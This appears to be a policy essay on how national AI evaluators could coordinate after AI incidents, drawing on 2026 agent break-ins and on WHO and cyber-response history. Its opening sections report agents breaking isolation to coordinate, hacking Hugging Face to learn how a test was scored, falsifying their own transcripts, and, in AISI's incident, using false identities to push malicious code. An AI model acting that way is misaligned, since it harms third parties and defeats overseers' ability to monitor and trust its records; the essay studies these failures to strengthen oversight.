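In the second week of July, during a large OpenAI cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that, according to OpenAI and independent investigators, the intrusion was detected about a week after it happened.

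On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms for the outside check with two non-profits: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first data had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied nearly 1,200, this time choosing agents that had used the main message board. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95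 per cent of the board's activity. Any evaluator could use this check when a company under investigation chooses which files to hand over.

The records had other faults. Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. The agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent contained false entries. The falsifications that were found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Hashing the files afterwards would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

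The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. The same amount would be about 4 per cent of CAISI's annual allocation.

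The investigators never ran the main model involved, so they could not reproduce the break-in with it. OpenAI said this unreleased research model was no longer available to its own researchers either. The agreed terms excluded the extent of the damage and whether OpenAI's fixes would work, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. All the main evidence came from OpenAI's side. The report describes in detail what the agents did and why, but it does not verify the claim that the problem is fixed.

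No national evaluator appears in the published account of the investigation, and there is no record of evaluators communicating with each other about the break-in. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

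### The Australian health portal

The break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, is the closest real case to the imagined hospital. It is unusually well documented because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates below are Australian and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

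| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
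| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the break-in | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement reaches the Australian public | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the break-in for the first 54 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it only when reviewing billions of past agent runs, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to establish why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI then took another month to notify Australia. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

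So 83 of the 97 days had passed before the Australian government received a message. A channel between the Australian and American evaluators could have shortened that period only if OpenAI had told the Americans first. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes the mailbox as one that researchers normally use to report possible flaws. A named contact would have saved at least the day and a half before somebody opened the email.

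Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, with help from its penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses. This proved that an intruder could have got in, but investigators needed OpenAI's records or traces on the server to show that an OpenAI agent had done so. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation.

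The official account also changed as officials learned more. Albanese first warned that three other government sites might be affected. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contacts with them as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, however, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both descriptions could be honest, since the agent took only public information from that site, but a government deciding whether to treat an intrusion as an attack would want to know about the failed attempt.

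Australia's AI Safety Institute had signed an agreement with AISI in May to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, but it took nine days to hear about a break-in at an Australian government agency. A foreign evaluator that called the institute during the first week would probably have reached people who knew nothing about the incident. There is no record of the institute discussing the break-in with its British or American counterparts.

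### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. It later found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm.

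The activity had gone on for up to three days before anyone noticed, but AISI verified it much faster than anyone verified the other two agent incidents. It published its findings about a week after the discovery. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had to negotiate for access. AISI knew the exact model versions, had the transcripts and could question the people who had designed the test.

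AISI had a conflict of interest in investigating itself, and it planned an independent review by METR. It also told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and continued to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI. The report lists no foreign evaluator among those AISI informed. This was a missed opportunity, because other evaluators may well have been running similar tests with the same settings, which AISI described as common practice.

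Explaining the behaviour took much longer than confirming it. On 23 October, 87 days after the discovery, AISI published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

In the meantime, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume, after changes to internet controls, monitoring and test design. So for about two months, including when Australia received OpenAI's email, the best-funded national evaluator was poorly placed to help another government reproduce a break-in.

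### The dispute over British access

In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models together and share access to them. Late that year, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

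Access to new American models was less certain. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic later withheld its newest version of Mythos from AISI without explanation. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reports.

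On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

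On this account, Britain would get access later. AISI had typically tested models before their release, but these models were already public. It could presumably use them as any customer could, but it could not measure their full abilities without the developers' help to switch off the misuse filters.

The interruption may have been narrower than the headlines suggested. On 28 September, AISI published a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which attacked software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

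The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. American developers could now give Britain early access without conflict with the administration, according to Rozen's Reuters account. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. By December, AISI had regained deep access to OpenAI's models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their usual safeguards.

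The reversal was reported seventeen days after the request was, which is fairly quick for a disagreement between governments but almost three times as long as AISI took to publish on Mythos. Politicians seem to have settled the dispute. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III at which ministers and technology executives had talked. More than two years of joint testing had not prevented the dispute, and there is no public sign that the technical staff's contacts helped to end it. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

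The dispute concerned routine tests of new models, so it is only indirect evidence of what US officials would do in an emergency, and no case in 2026 gave direct evidence. They might be more willing to let an ally test a model suspected of breaking into one of the ally's hospitals, particularly if they expected the test to clear an American company. They might also refuse because they feared the test would implicate the company.

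### Voluntary access and legal powers

Almost all the access that outside testers had in these cases was voluntary. The companies that signed testing agreements with CAISI in May also agreed to let AISI test their models before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August under an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Britain has not tried to give its testers more power. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, and it offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

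Voluntary access can be extensive. AISI could run models with their misuse filters off, and OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Companies may be more willing to reveal this much when they choose the recipient and agree on the terms. But a company can stop giving access at any time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the evaluator may never learn why.

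The EU's AI Office is less exposed to this because, since August, it has been able to fine a company that refuses it access. A White House request cannot cancel that legal duty, although it could force a company to defy one government or the other. But compelling access is slow at first, because the office must consult member states before it can demand a model. Its first formal step, in late August, was only to ask for information. The AI Act also applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so the office probably could not demand an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

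A legal demand also cannot bring back a model that no longer exists in usable form. OpenAI had taken the Hugging Face model offline before the investigators arrived. In the first days after an incident, a rule requiring companies to preserve the exact model and its logs may therefore be more useful than a right to test the model. Companies and their governments also have less reason to resist preservation, because it discloses nothing.

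American policy has moved towards compulsory reporting. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Rozen. If such a rule had applied in August and OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in as soon as it documented it, Washington would have learned of the break-in about four weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. Australia would have benefited only if Washington had passed the report on. A standing channel between evaluators could carry such a report if the American evaluator received it and officials allowed the evaluator to share the contents.

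Even then, Australia would have received only a notification, not a verified finding. A duty to report to Washington gives no foreign evaluator access to a model or its transcripts. The EU's powers do give access, but only to the AI Office, and other members of the Network would depend on what it was allowed to tell them.

### A time budget for the hospital case

The imagined hospital case helps separate the delays that evaluators can reduce from those they cannot. Suppose countries A and B are allies, the suspected model belongs to a company in A, and the two evaluators go through the six steps from notification to release in order. The table compares two teams that have never worked together with two that have run joint tests and keep a standing channel. All the durations are assumptions, though the 2026 cases give a rough idea of scale for some.

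| Step | Assumed days without preparation | Assumed days with joint practice and a standing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Notify and preserve the evidence | 5 | 1 |
| Get access to the model and records | 14 | 14 |
| Set up the test | 10 | 3 |
| Run it | 2 | 2 |
| Reconcile the results | 10 | 3 |
| Clear the finding for release | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **48** | **30** |

The five days for notification match the time between OpenAI's email and Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw. The fortnight for access is slightly shorter than the dispute over British testing lasted. Running the test takes little time in either column because agents work fast. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve a simulated company network, but AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. Ten days to copy the relevant parts of a hospital's network may therefore be optimistic, even though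 the investigators would be copying a real network.

Preparation saves 18 days in this example, 14 of them in set-up and reconciliation. Teams that have worked together can start with common software, an agreed scoring method and some idea of which settings often cause problems. The joint tests give modest support for this, since members reviewed their results faster when they had agreed on prompts and software beforehand. Nobody has measured how many days earlier joint work would save after a real incident.

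Access and clearance take 21 days in both columns, which is 44 per cent of the total for the unprepared teams and 70 per cent for the prepared ones. These delays can come from a company's lawyers, a classification rule or a ministry that wants to do its own review first, none of which depends on how well the testers know each other.

Preparation saves less time if the teams build the copy of the hospital's network while they wait for the model. The totals would then be 38 and 27 days, a saving of 11 days instead of 18, because set-up would fit within the two-week wait whether it took three days or ten.

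If the company or its government withholds access for 60 days, the total rises to 84 days without preparation and 73 with it, a saving of only 13 per cent. With an open-weight model that B can download at once, preparation cuts the total from 34 days to 16, a saving of more than half. Joint practice therefore helps most where access is already easy. In the published record of 2026, easy access mostly means open-weight models such as Kimi K3, while the agents in the break-ins ran on closed models.

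Governments could also prepare for access and clearance, but they would need lawyers and ministers as well as testers. A contract signed before an incident could oblige a developer to preserve the model afterwards, admit a named evaluator within a set time and follow fixed rules on what it may remove from the findings. The two governments could name the officials who approve a release. If this cut the wait for access to three days and clearance to two, the prepared teams would finish in 11 days instead of 27, a larger saving than joint practice produced when the teams worked in parallel. But AISI's voluntary agreements with developers did not stop the White House from asking for a delay in September, so B would also want a commitment from A's government not to block access after an incident.

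B's ministers could learn some of what happened before the whole process finished. The hospital's responders could probably confirm within days that somebody had broken in. The company's transcripts could then link the break-in to a particular agent before anyone reran the model. Wijk and colleagues worked this way at OpenAI, reconstructing a break-in by hundreds of agents from records alone. B's evaluator could ask for the transcripts first and negotiate for access to the model while reading them.

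## What pandemic response suggests

Health authorities have long checked alarming reports across borders, and their experience gives some idea of how much earlier practice helps. When an outbreak is reported abroad, another government usually holds the samples and patient records, and other countries have to decide within days whether to restrict travel. The World Health Organization (WHO) has legal rules for such situations, and its partner laboratories have exchanged influenza viruses for more than seventy years.

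### How WHO checks a report

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after a slow official response to SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new pneumonia that spread from southern China in 2002–03 and killed 774 people. The full text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires each country to name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office also collects information from the country's hospitals, ports and ministries and passes WHO's messages to them. Australia had no such office for AI at the time of the Medicare break-in.

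Annex 2 of the Regulations is a flow chart for deciding whether to notify WHO. Smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza always qualify. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

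Two yeses are enough, so a government may have to report an outbreak before anyone knows the cause. The Regulations also set deadlines.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess an urgent event at national level | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO if the event may be an international emergency | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Report a risk found abroad, for example through an infected traveller | 24 hours after receiving the evidence, where practicable |
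| Answer a WHO request for verification with whatever information is available | 24 hours |

The first two total three days, but the count starts only when a report reaches national officials. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted in 2006 that local and regional authorities would have more effect on reporting speed.

WHO can follow up a news story or a doctor's email about an outbreak without waiting for the government concerned to report it, but must then ask that government to verify it. WHO had worked this way for years before the International Health Regulations were rewritten in 2005. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the 246 outbreaks that WHO circulated to health officials between July 1997 and July 1999. Unofficial sources supplied 71 per cent of the first reports. WHO usually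 verified important events within 48 hours, and only two of the 246 outbreaks could not be substantiated. But where the starting date was known, WHO first heard of the outbreak a median of 18 days after it began, and official sources were no quicker than unofficial ones.

Two days is less impressive than it sounds, because verification in the Regulations means that a government supplies information confirming the status of an event on its own territory. WHO can offer to send experts, but the government may refuse. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be B asking A's government whether a model had escaped and recording its answer.

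If a government refuses help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Governments that report early get some protection, because WHO generally keeps their information from other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally or found that local control is likely to fail.

Under amendments that took effect in September 2025, WHO should share information about a country that has refused help, whereas before it was only permitted to. The amendments also require each country to name an authority that coordinates the Regulations at home, and they add clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause to the events that officials must assess using the flow chart. They create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text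 applies to 182 of the 196 parties. South Centre (2025) notes that the United States formally rejected the amendments. The amended rules still do not let WHO enter a country or take a sample there without the government's consent.

### The month it took to identify SARS

On 15 March 2003, WHO knew of more than 150 new suspected cases of SARS in several countries but did not know the cause. It telephoned laboratories that weekend, and all of them agreed to help. *SARS and Population Health Technology* gives the total as 11 laboratories in nine countries. According to *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Stöhr, 2003), the laboratories held a daily conference call and posted microscope pictures, test protocols and genetic sequences on a secure website. Several laboratories could therefore study samples from the same patient at the same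 time and compare results as they came in.

Members also agreed to use each other's data only for the joint project and to get permission from the laboratory that produced a result before sharing it with outsiders. They kept sample data separate from epidemiological data so that their figures would not conflict with governments' official case counts.

The first results pointed to the wrong family of viruses. On 18 March, laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong reported signs of a paramyxovirus, a family that includes measles, and the Hong Kong results suggested a recently discovered member called human metapneumovirus. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered it sent a car to Frankfurt overnight for samples, and on 21 March reported that it had not found the virus in them. The same day, the University of Hong Kong announced that it had grown an unknown virus from two patients. SARS patients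 had rising levels of antibodies to this virus, while blood donated long before the outbreak had none. On 23 March, eight days after the first telephone calls, an American laboratory confirmed that the virus was a coronavirus.

Showing that the coronavirus caused the disease took another 24 days. Laboratories kept finding metapneumovirus in some patients, so the two viruses might have been causing the disease together. Dutch researchers infected some monkeys with the coronavirus, some with metapneumovirus and some with both. The coronavirus alone produced the full disease, while metapneumovirus alone caused a mild cold. Monkeys given both viruses were no sicker than those given only the coronavirus. The network announced on 16 April that the coronavirus was the cause.

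The hospital's investigators would face a similar delay between finding a suspect and ruling out the alternatives. They might show within days that one company's agent had been in the hospital's system, but need weeks to establish whether a second agent had copied the files.

The time saved by the network itself is hard to estimate. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) reports that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States isolated the virus almost simultaneously. One good laboratory working alone might therefore have found it nearly as soon. The network probably helped more in proving that the virus caused SARS, since it sent samples to laboratories in countries without cases, including the laboratory that ran the monkey experiment.

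The WHO laboratory network was also only partly prepared in advance. WHO put it together in a weekend, which fits the sceptical view that people find the contacts they need once a crisis begins. But WHO modelled it partly on its influenza network and chose laboratories that had worked on its investigations before.

The laboratories also started very late. The outbreak began on 16 November 2002, and China's health ministry reported it to WHO 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes the delay to weak field investigation and laboratory testing in southern China, as well as a lack of openness. The final identification came 151 days after the outbreak began, and the network was at work for the last 32. If the network had worked twice as fast, the total would have fallen by only 11 per cent.

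WHO had asked China about respiratory disease much earlier. It requested information on 5 and 11 December 2002, after reports of an influenza outbreak, and received a detailed answer on the 12th. Chinese laboratories had examined 23 influenza viruses and found that all but one were type B, and the number of cases was normal for the season. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, recall that WHO found this reassuring. But Guangdong probably had two outbreaks at the time, influenza and the beginnings of SARS, and the answer, which may have been honest, covered only influenza. Similarly, if B asked whether a particular model had broken into its hospital, it might get a truthful "no" while a different model was still inside.

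China reported the next case sooner. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* records that the ministry told WHO on 26 December 2003 about a new patient in Guangzhou, who had fallen ill about ten days earlier. Four laboratories worked together to identify this case and three others. It may have helped that the laboratories now had tests and knew what to look for. But the government had also dismissed its health minister over the first outbreak, so officials had another reason to report promptly.

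### Tests with known answers

Laboratories that share results need to know how far they can trust each other's work. Since 2007, WHO has run proficiency tests for the national laboratories in its influenza network. Each laboratory reports which samples in a coded panel contain influenza and of what type, and the organiser checks the reports against the known answers. Influenza viruses change from year to year, so a panel can expose a test that worked on older strains but misses a new one.

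The first such exercise for SARS illustrates what a panel catches. Drosten, Doerr and colleagues (2004), in *SARS Molecular Detection External Quality Assurance*, sent ten samples to each of 58 laboratories in 38 countries. Seven samples contained inactivated virus, at 94 to 940,000 copies of its genetic material per millilitre, and three contained none. To pass, a laboratory had to detect the virus in the four strongest samples and report nothing in the three blanks. Fifty-one passed. Of the seven that failed, three missed the virus, three reported it in blanks, and one did both.

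The results also show that a negative answer is less reliable when the sample is weak. Every laboratory found the virus in the strongest sample, but only 43 per cent found it in the weakest. If three laboratories of average skill tested the weakest sample independently, there would be about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.57³) that at least one would find the virus.

More laboratories also produce more false alarms. Four of the 58 reported virus in at least one of their three blank samples. If 11 similar laboratories each tested three blanks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − (54/58)¹¹, or 54 per cent. A network that treats any single positive as a finding will often be wrong, so it needs a rule for confirming positives at another laboratory.

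Membership of WHO's SARS network made no clear difference to the scores. On the three weakest samples, member laboratories found the virus 80 per cent of the time and the others 62 per cent, but chance could explain the gap (p = 0.11). Of the technical factors that Drosten and colleagues examined, only using a commercial test kit clearly helped. The network may still have raised the general standard, because 42 of the 58 laboratories used at least one procedure that WHO had put online during the outbreak. That benefit would have come from sharing methods, which can help non-members as much as members.

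The joint tests of AI models lack the most useful feature of a panel, which is that the organiser knows the right answers in advance. They can only compare evaluators with one another, because nobody knows beforehand what score a model ought to get. A panel for incident work would be fairly easy to make. An organiser could run an open-weight agent in a simulated hospital network and collect ten sets of logs, seven with break-ins of varying subtlety and three without any. The evaluators would learn how often each of them misses a break-in and how often it reports one that never happened, and no company would have to reveal anything. The exercise would not prepare them for a company that handed over the wrong logs, just as a virus panel cannot show whether a hospital has mixed up its patients' samples.

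### Who owns a sample

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the influenza network, which had been exchanging viruses for over half a century. Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, and WHO's laboratories needed its samples to see whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. But Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia had given the virus away and might not be able to afford the vaccine. Supari claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country and demanded a share of the benefits.

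Governments took until 2011 to agree on a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts in advance, usually promising WHO part of the vaccine they make in a pandemic, free or at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay towards its costs.

The settlement covers only influenza. Governments tried to strike a similar bargain for other diseases in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, but left the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits for later. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Negotiators did not finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2026.

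Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main dispute that July. Developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then be unable to tell which company had used a sequence, and so couldn't claim vaccines in return. By September, delegates had moved closer on some points but were still debating which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A two-week round in November made progress on both access and benefits, and three more rounds are due by March (AFP, via Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize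 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

AI evaluators could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Some members of the Network have mostly translated and marked answers in joint tests that others designed and ran. If B hands over its hospital's logs and receives only a one-page conclusion, while A's evaluator and the company learn how to improve their products, B has less reason to cooperate next time. The two governments could agree in advance what B gets in return, such as the transcripts or the right to watch the reproduction runs.

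Exchange can also continue while a political dispute remains unresolved, if both sides gain from it. Although WHO does not recognise Taiwan's influenza centre as a member of its network, Taiwan has sent viruses to the network's main laboratories since 1979, according to *Challenges and Strategies of Laboratory Diagnosis for Newly Emerging Influenza Viruses*.

### Results that laboratories could not release

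WHO first heard about COVID-19 through public reports. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day later than the International Health Regulations allow.

In early January 2020, Chinese laboratories knew more about the new coronavirus than officials had disclosed. A commercial laboratory in Guangzhou had sequenced most of its genome by 27 December 2019, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had a complete sequence by 2 January. On 3 January, the National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence two days later and told the authorities. No sequence was public until 11 January, when Zhang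 allowed Edward Holmes, a collaborator in Australia, to post one online. An Associated Press investigation published in June 2020 documented much of this delay.

Two days after the sequence appeared, WHO published a test for the virus from a Berlin laboratory led by Christian Drosten, who had also led the study of the SARS panel. The team had begun designing the test before the sequence was released, using the SARS virus and its relatives. This preparation was very useful, but at least nine days had passed between the first complete sequence and its publication. Better-prepared laboratories could have saved a day or so at most, while permission to publish on 2 January would have saved more than a week.

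The release of the sequence gives some support to both sides of the argument about channels. Personal contact between two scientists who had worked together for years got the sequence out despite a government order, as supporters of such contacts might hope. But the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Few people would take that risk, and the staff of a national evaluator are in a worse position than a university professor because their information may be classified.

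The sequence also couldn't show whether people were infecting each other, which was the most urgent question. Investigators needed patient records and contact tracing to answer it, and China confirmed human-to-human transmission only on 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisory committee had failed to agree on whether to declare one.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted anything

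The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls in the rich world, which made many people doubt that such scores measured anything useful.

Later research is divided. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another did have fewer infections. A year later, Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, because well-prepared countries tend to count COVID-19 deaths more completely, and adjusted for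 age, because those countries also tend to have older populations. With these changes, high-scoring countries did better on average, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some members of the team had helped to create the index, but both adjustments are reasonable.

I don't think either result settles much about evaluators. National death rates reflect two years of lockdowns, vaccination and public behaviour, and the speed of the first laboratory finding plays a small part in them. The American case is still a good reason not to score preparation by what exists on paper. Governments could count agreements signed, contacts named and workshops held, and learn little about whether anyone would answer the phone. They would learn more from an unannounced drill that timed how long an evaluator took to get a company to preserve its logs.

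### Where a model differs from a virus

Laboratories could identify the SARS virus without China's permission because infected people had carried it to Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore, Canada and Germany. Laboratories in Beijing and Guangdong joined the network only in early April, after the others had found the coronavirus. Any laboratory with a sample could grow more of the virus and send it to others. An AI agent leaves traces in the systems it enters but usually no copy of itself, so the AI company may hold the only one. After the Hugging Face break-in, even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use the main model involved.

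The comparison with SARS is much closer for an open-weight model. Eleven evaluators could download the same file on the same day, divide the possible explanations for an incident between them and compare logs every evening, much as those laboratories did. A closed model is most like the virus samples held by Indonesia or China, which other countries could study only if the holder agreed.

Health authorities can often go back to stored samples when a new question comes up, because a frozen virus stays the same for years. Chinese and WHO investigators could similarly go back to old case records in 2003. A company can replace an AI model overnight and may have little reason to keep the old version, so evaluators would need a preservation order to be able to re-examine it.

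Ownership claims and state control can restrict outbreak investigations as well as AI evaluations. Indonesia treated its viruses as national property, and Beijing controlled what Chinese laboratories could publish about SARS. But no company held trade secrets in the SARS virus, whereas evaluators investigating a closed AI model have to satisfy a company as well as a government. Their task is therefore probably harder than the pandemic record suggests.

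The comparison is even less encouraging when an investigation could assign blame. In March 2003 nobody thought that a government had deliberately spread SARS, and laboratories could share results without accusing anyone. Once a laboratory accident became a possible explanation for COVID-19, China withheld much of the information WHO's experts requested, and in 2025 they still could not establish where the virus had come from. An investigation into an AI break-in is likely to resemble the COVID-19 inquiry from the first day, because its findings may implicate a company or a government.

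Some of the health rules would still work between evaluators. An evaluator could apply a threshold like the one in Annex 2 without knowing the cause of an incident. B could ask whether the break-in at its hospital was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether the same agent might reach other countries and whether a government might mistake the break-in for an attack. If at least two answers were yes, B would call A that day, before anyone had identified a model. These questions would give governments a starting point for the escalation criteria they still lack.

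The duty to answer within 24 hours with whatever is available would also carry over. Under a rule like WHO's, a government that asked would get a provisional answer the next day and corrections later, without the month of checking that delayed OpenAI's message to Australia. The rule would have to bind companies as well as governments. Someone would also need the standing to ask, as WHO has for diseases. The Network has no comparable secretariat, so B would probably have to ask A directly.

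However, a deadline did not make China release the coronavirus sequence, and it would not make a ministry release a transcript it wanted to keep. The SARS laboratories could post their results for the other members without asking anyone because they had agreed on the terms before the first result came in. Governments could give their evaluators the same freedom to share a short list of facts, such as the model's version identifier, the times of its commands and the hashes of its logs.

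## What cooperation between cyber response teams suggests

Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs, also called CERTs) have exchanged facts like these across borders since the early 1990s. They help governments, companies and universities deal with break-ins and malicious software. A national team coordinates the response to serious incidents at home and takes calls from teams abroad. According to Dominioni and Hinkel's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), 96 per cent of European countries have a national team, compared with 59 per cent in Africa and 43 per cent in Oceania. In the hospital case, B's national team would probably be responding before any AI evaluator heard of the break-in.

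### From one worm to a worldwide forum

On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, brought the internet to a halt. Scientists at American universities took about two days to stop it. They mostly telephoned and emailed people they already knew, and even then some wondered whether a patch they had received was really a virus, or whether a caller was really from MIT. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had written the worm and intended it as a harmless experiment, but the scientists didn't need to know this to stop it.

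*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes what happened next, drawing on documents and interviews with 17 early leaders in the field. The American defence research agency that sponsored the internet set up a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, 34 days after the worm appeared, and the first call came that night. The centre promised a single point of contact at any hour. William Scherlis recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that it also gave institutions somewhere to share information they did not want to make public.

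Some of the first people to answer the phones had no background in computer security. They took down the details and passed them to specialists who worked office hours. A handbook from the late 1990s advised new teams that a recruit's willingness to follow procedures mattered far more than technical experience. An evaluator could staff a standing channel in the same way, without requiring its best testers to work overnight.

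A second worm, WANK, infected computers around the world in 1989 and showed that one American centre was not enough. Scientists at different sites each analysed it, and small errors in their analyses kept them from realising that they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later said that they would have been faster if they could have shared information "among trusted individuals". Their judgement is reasonable, but nobody measured the time lost. Two AI evaluators that studied the same escaped agent separately could make the same mistake.

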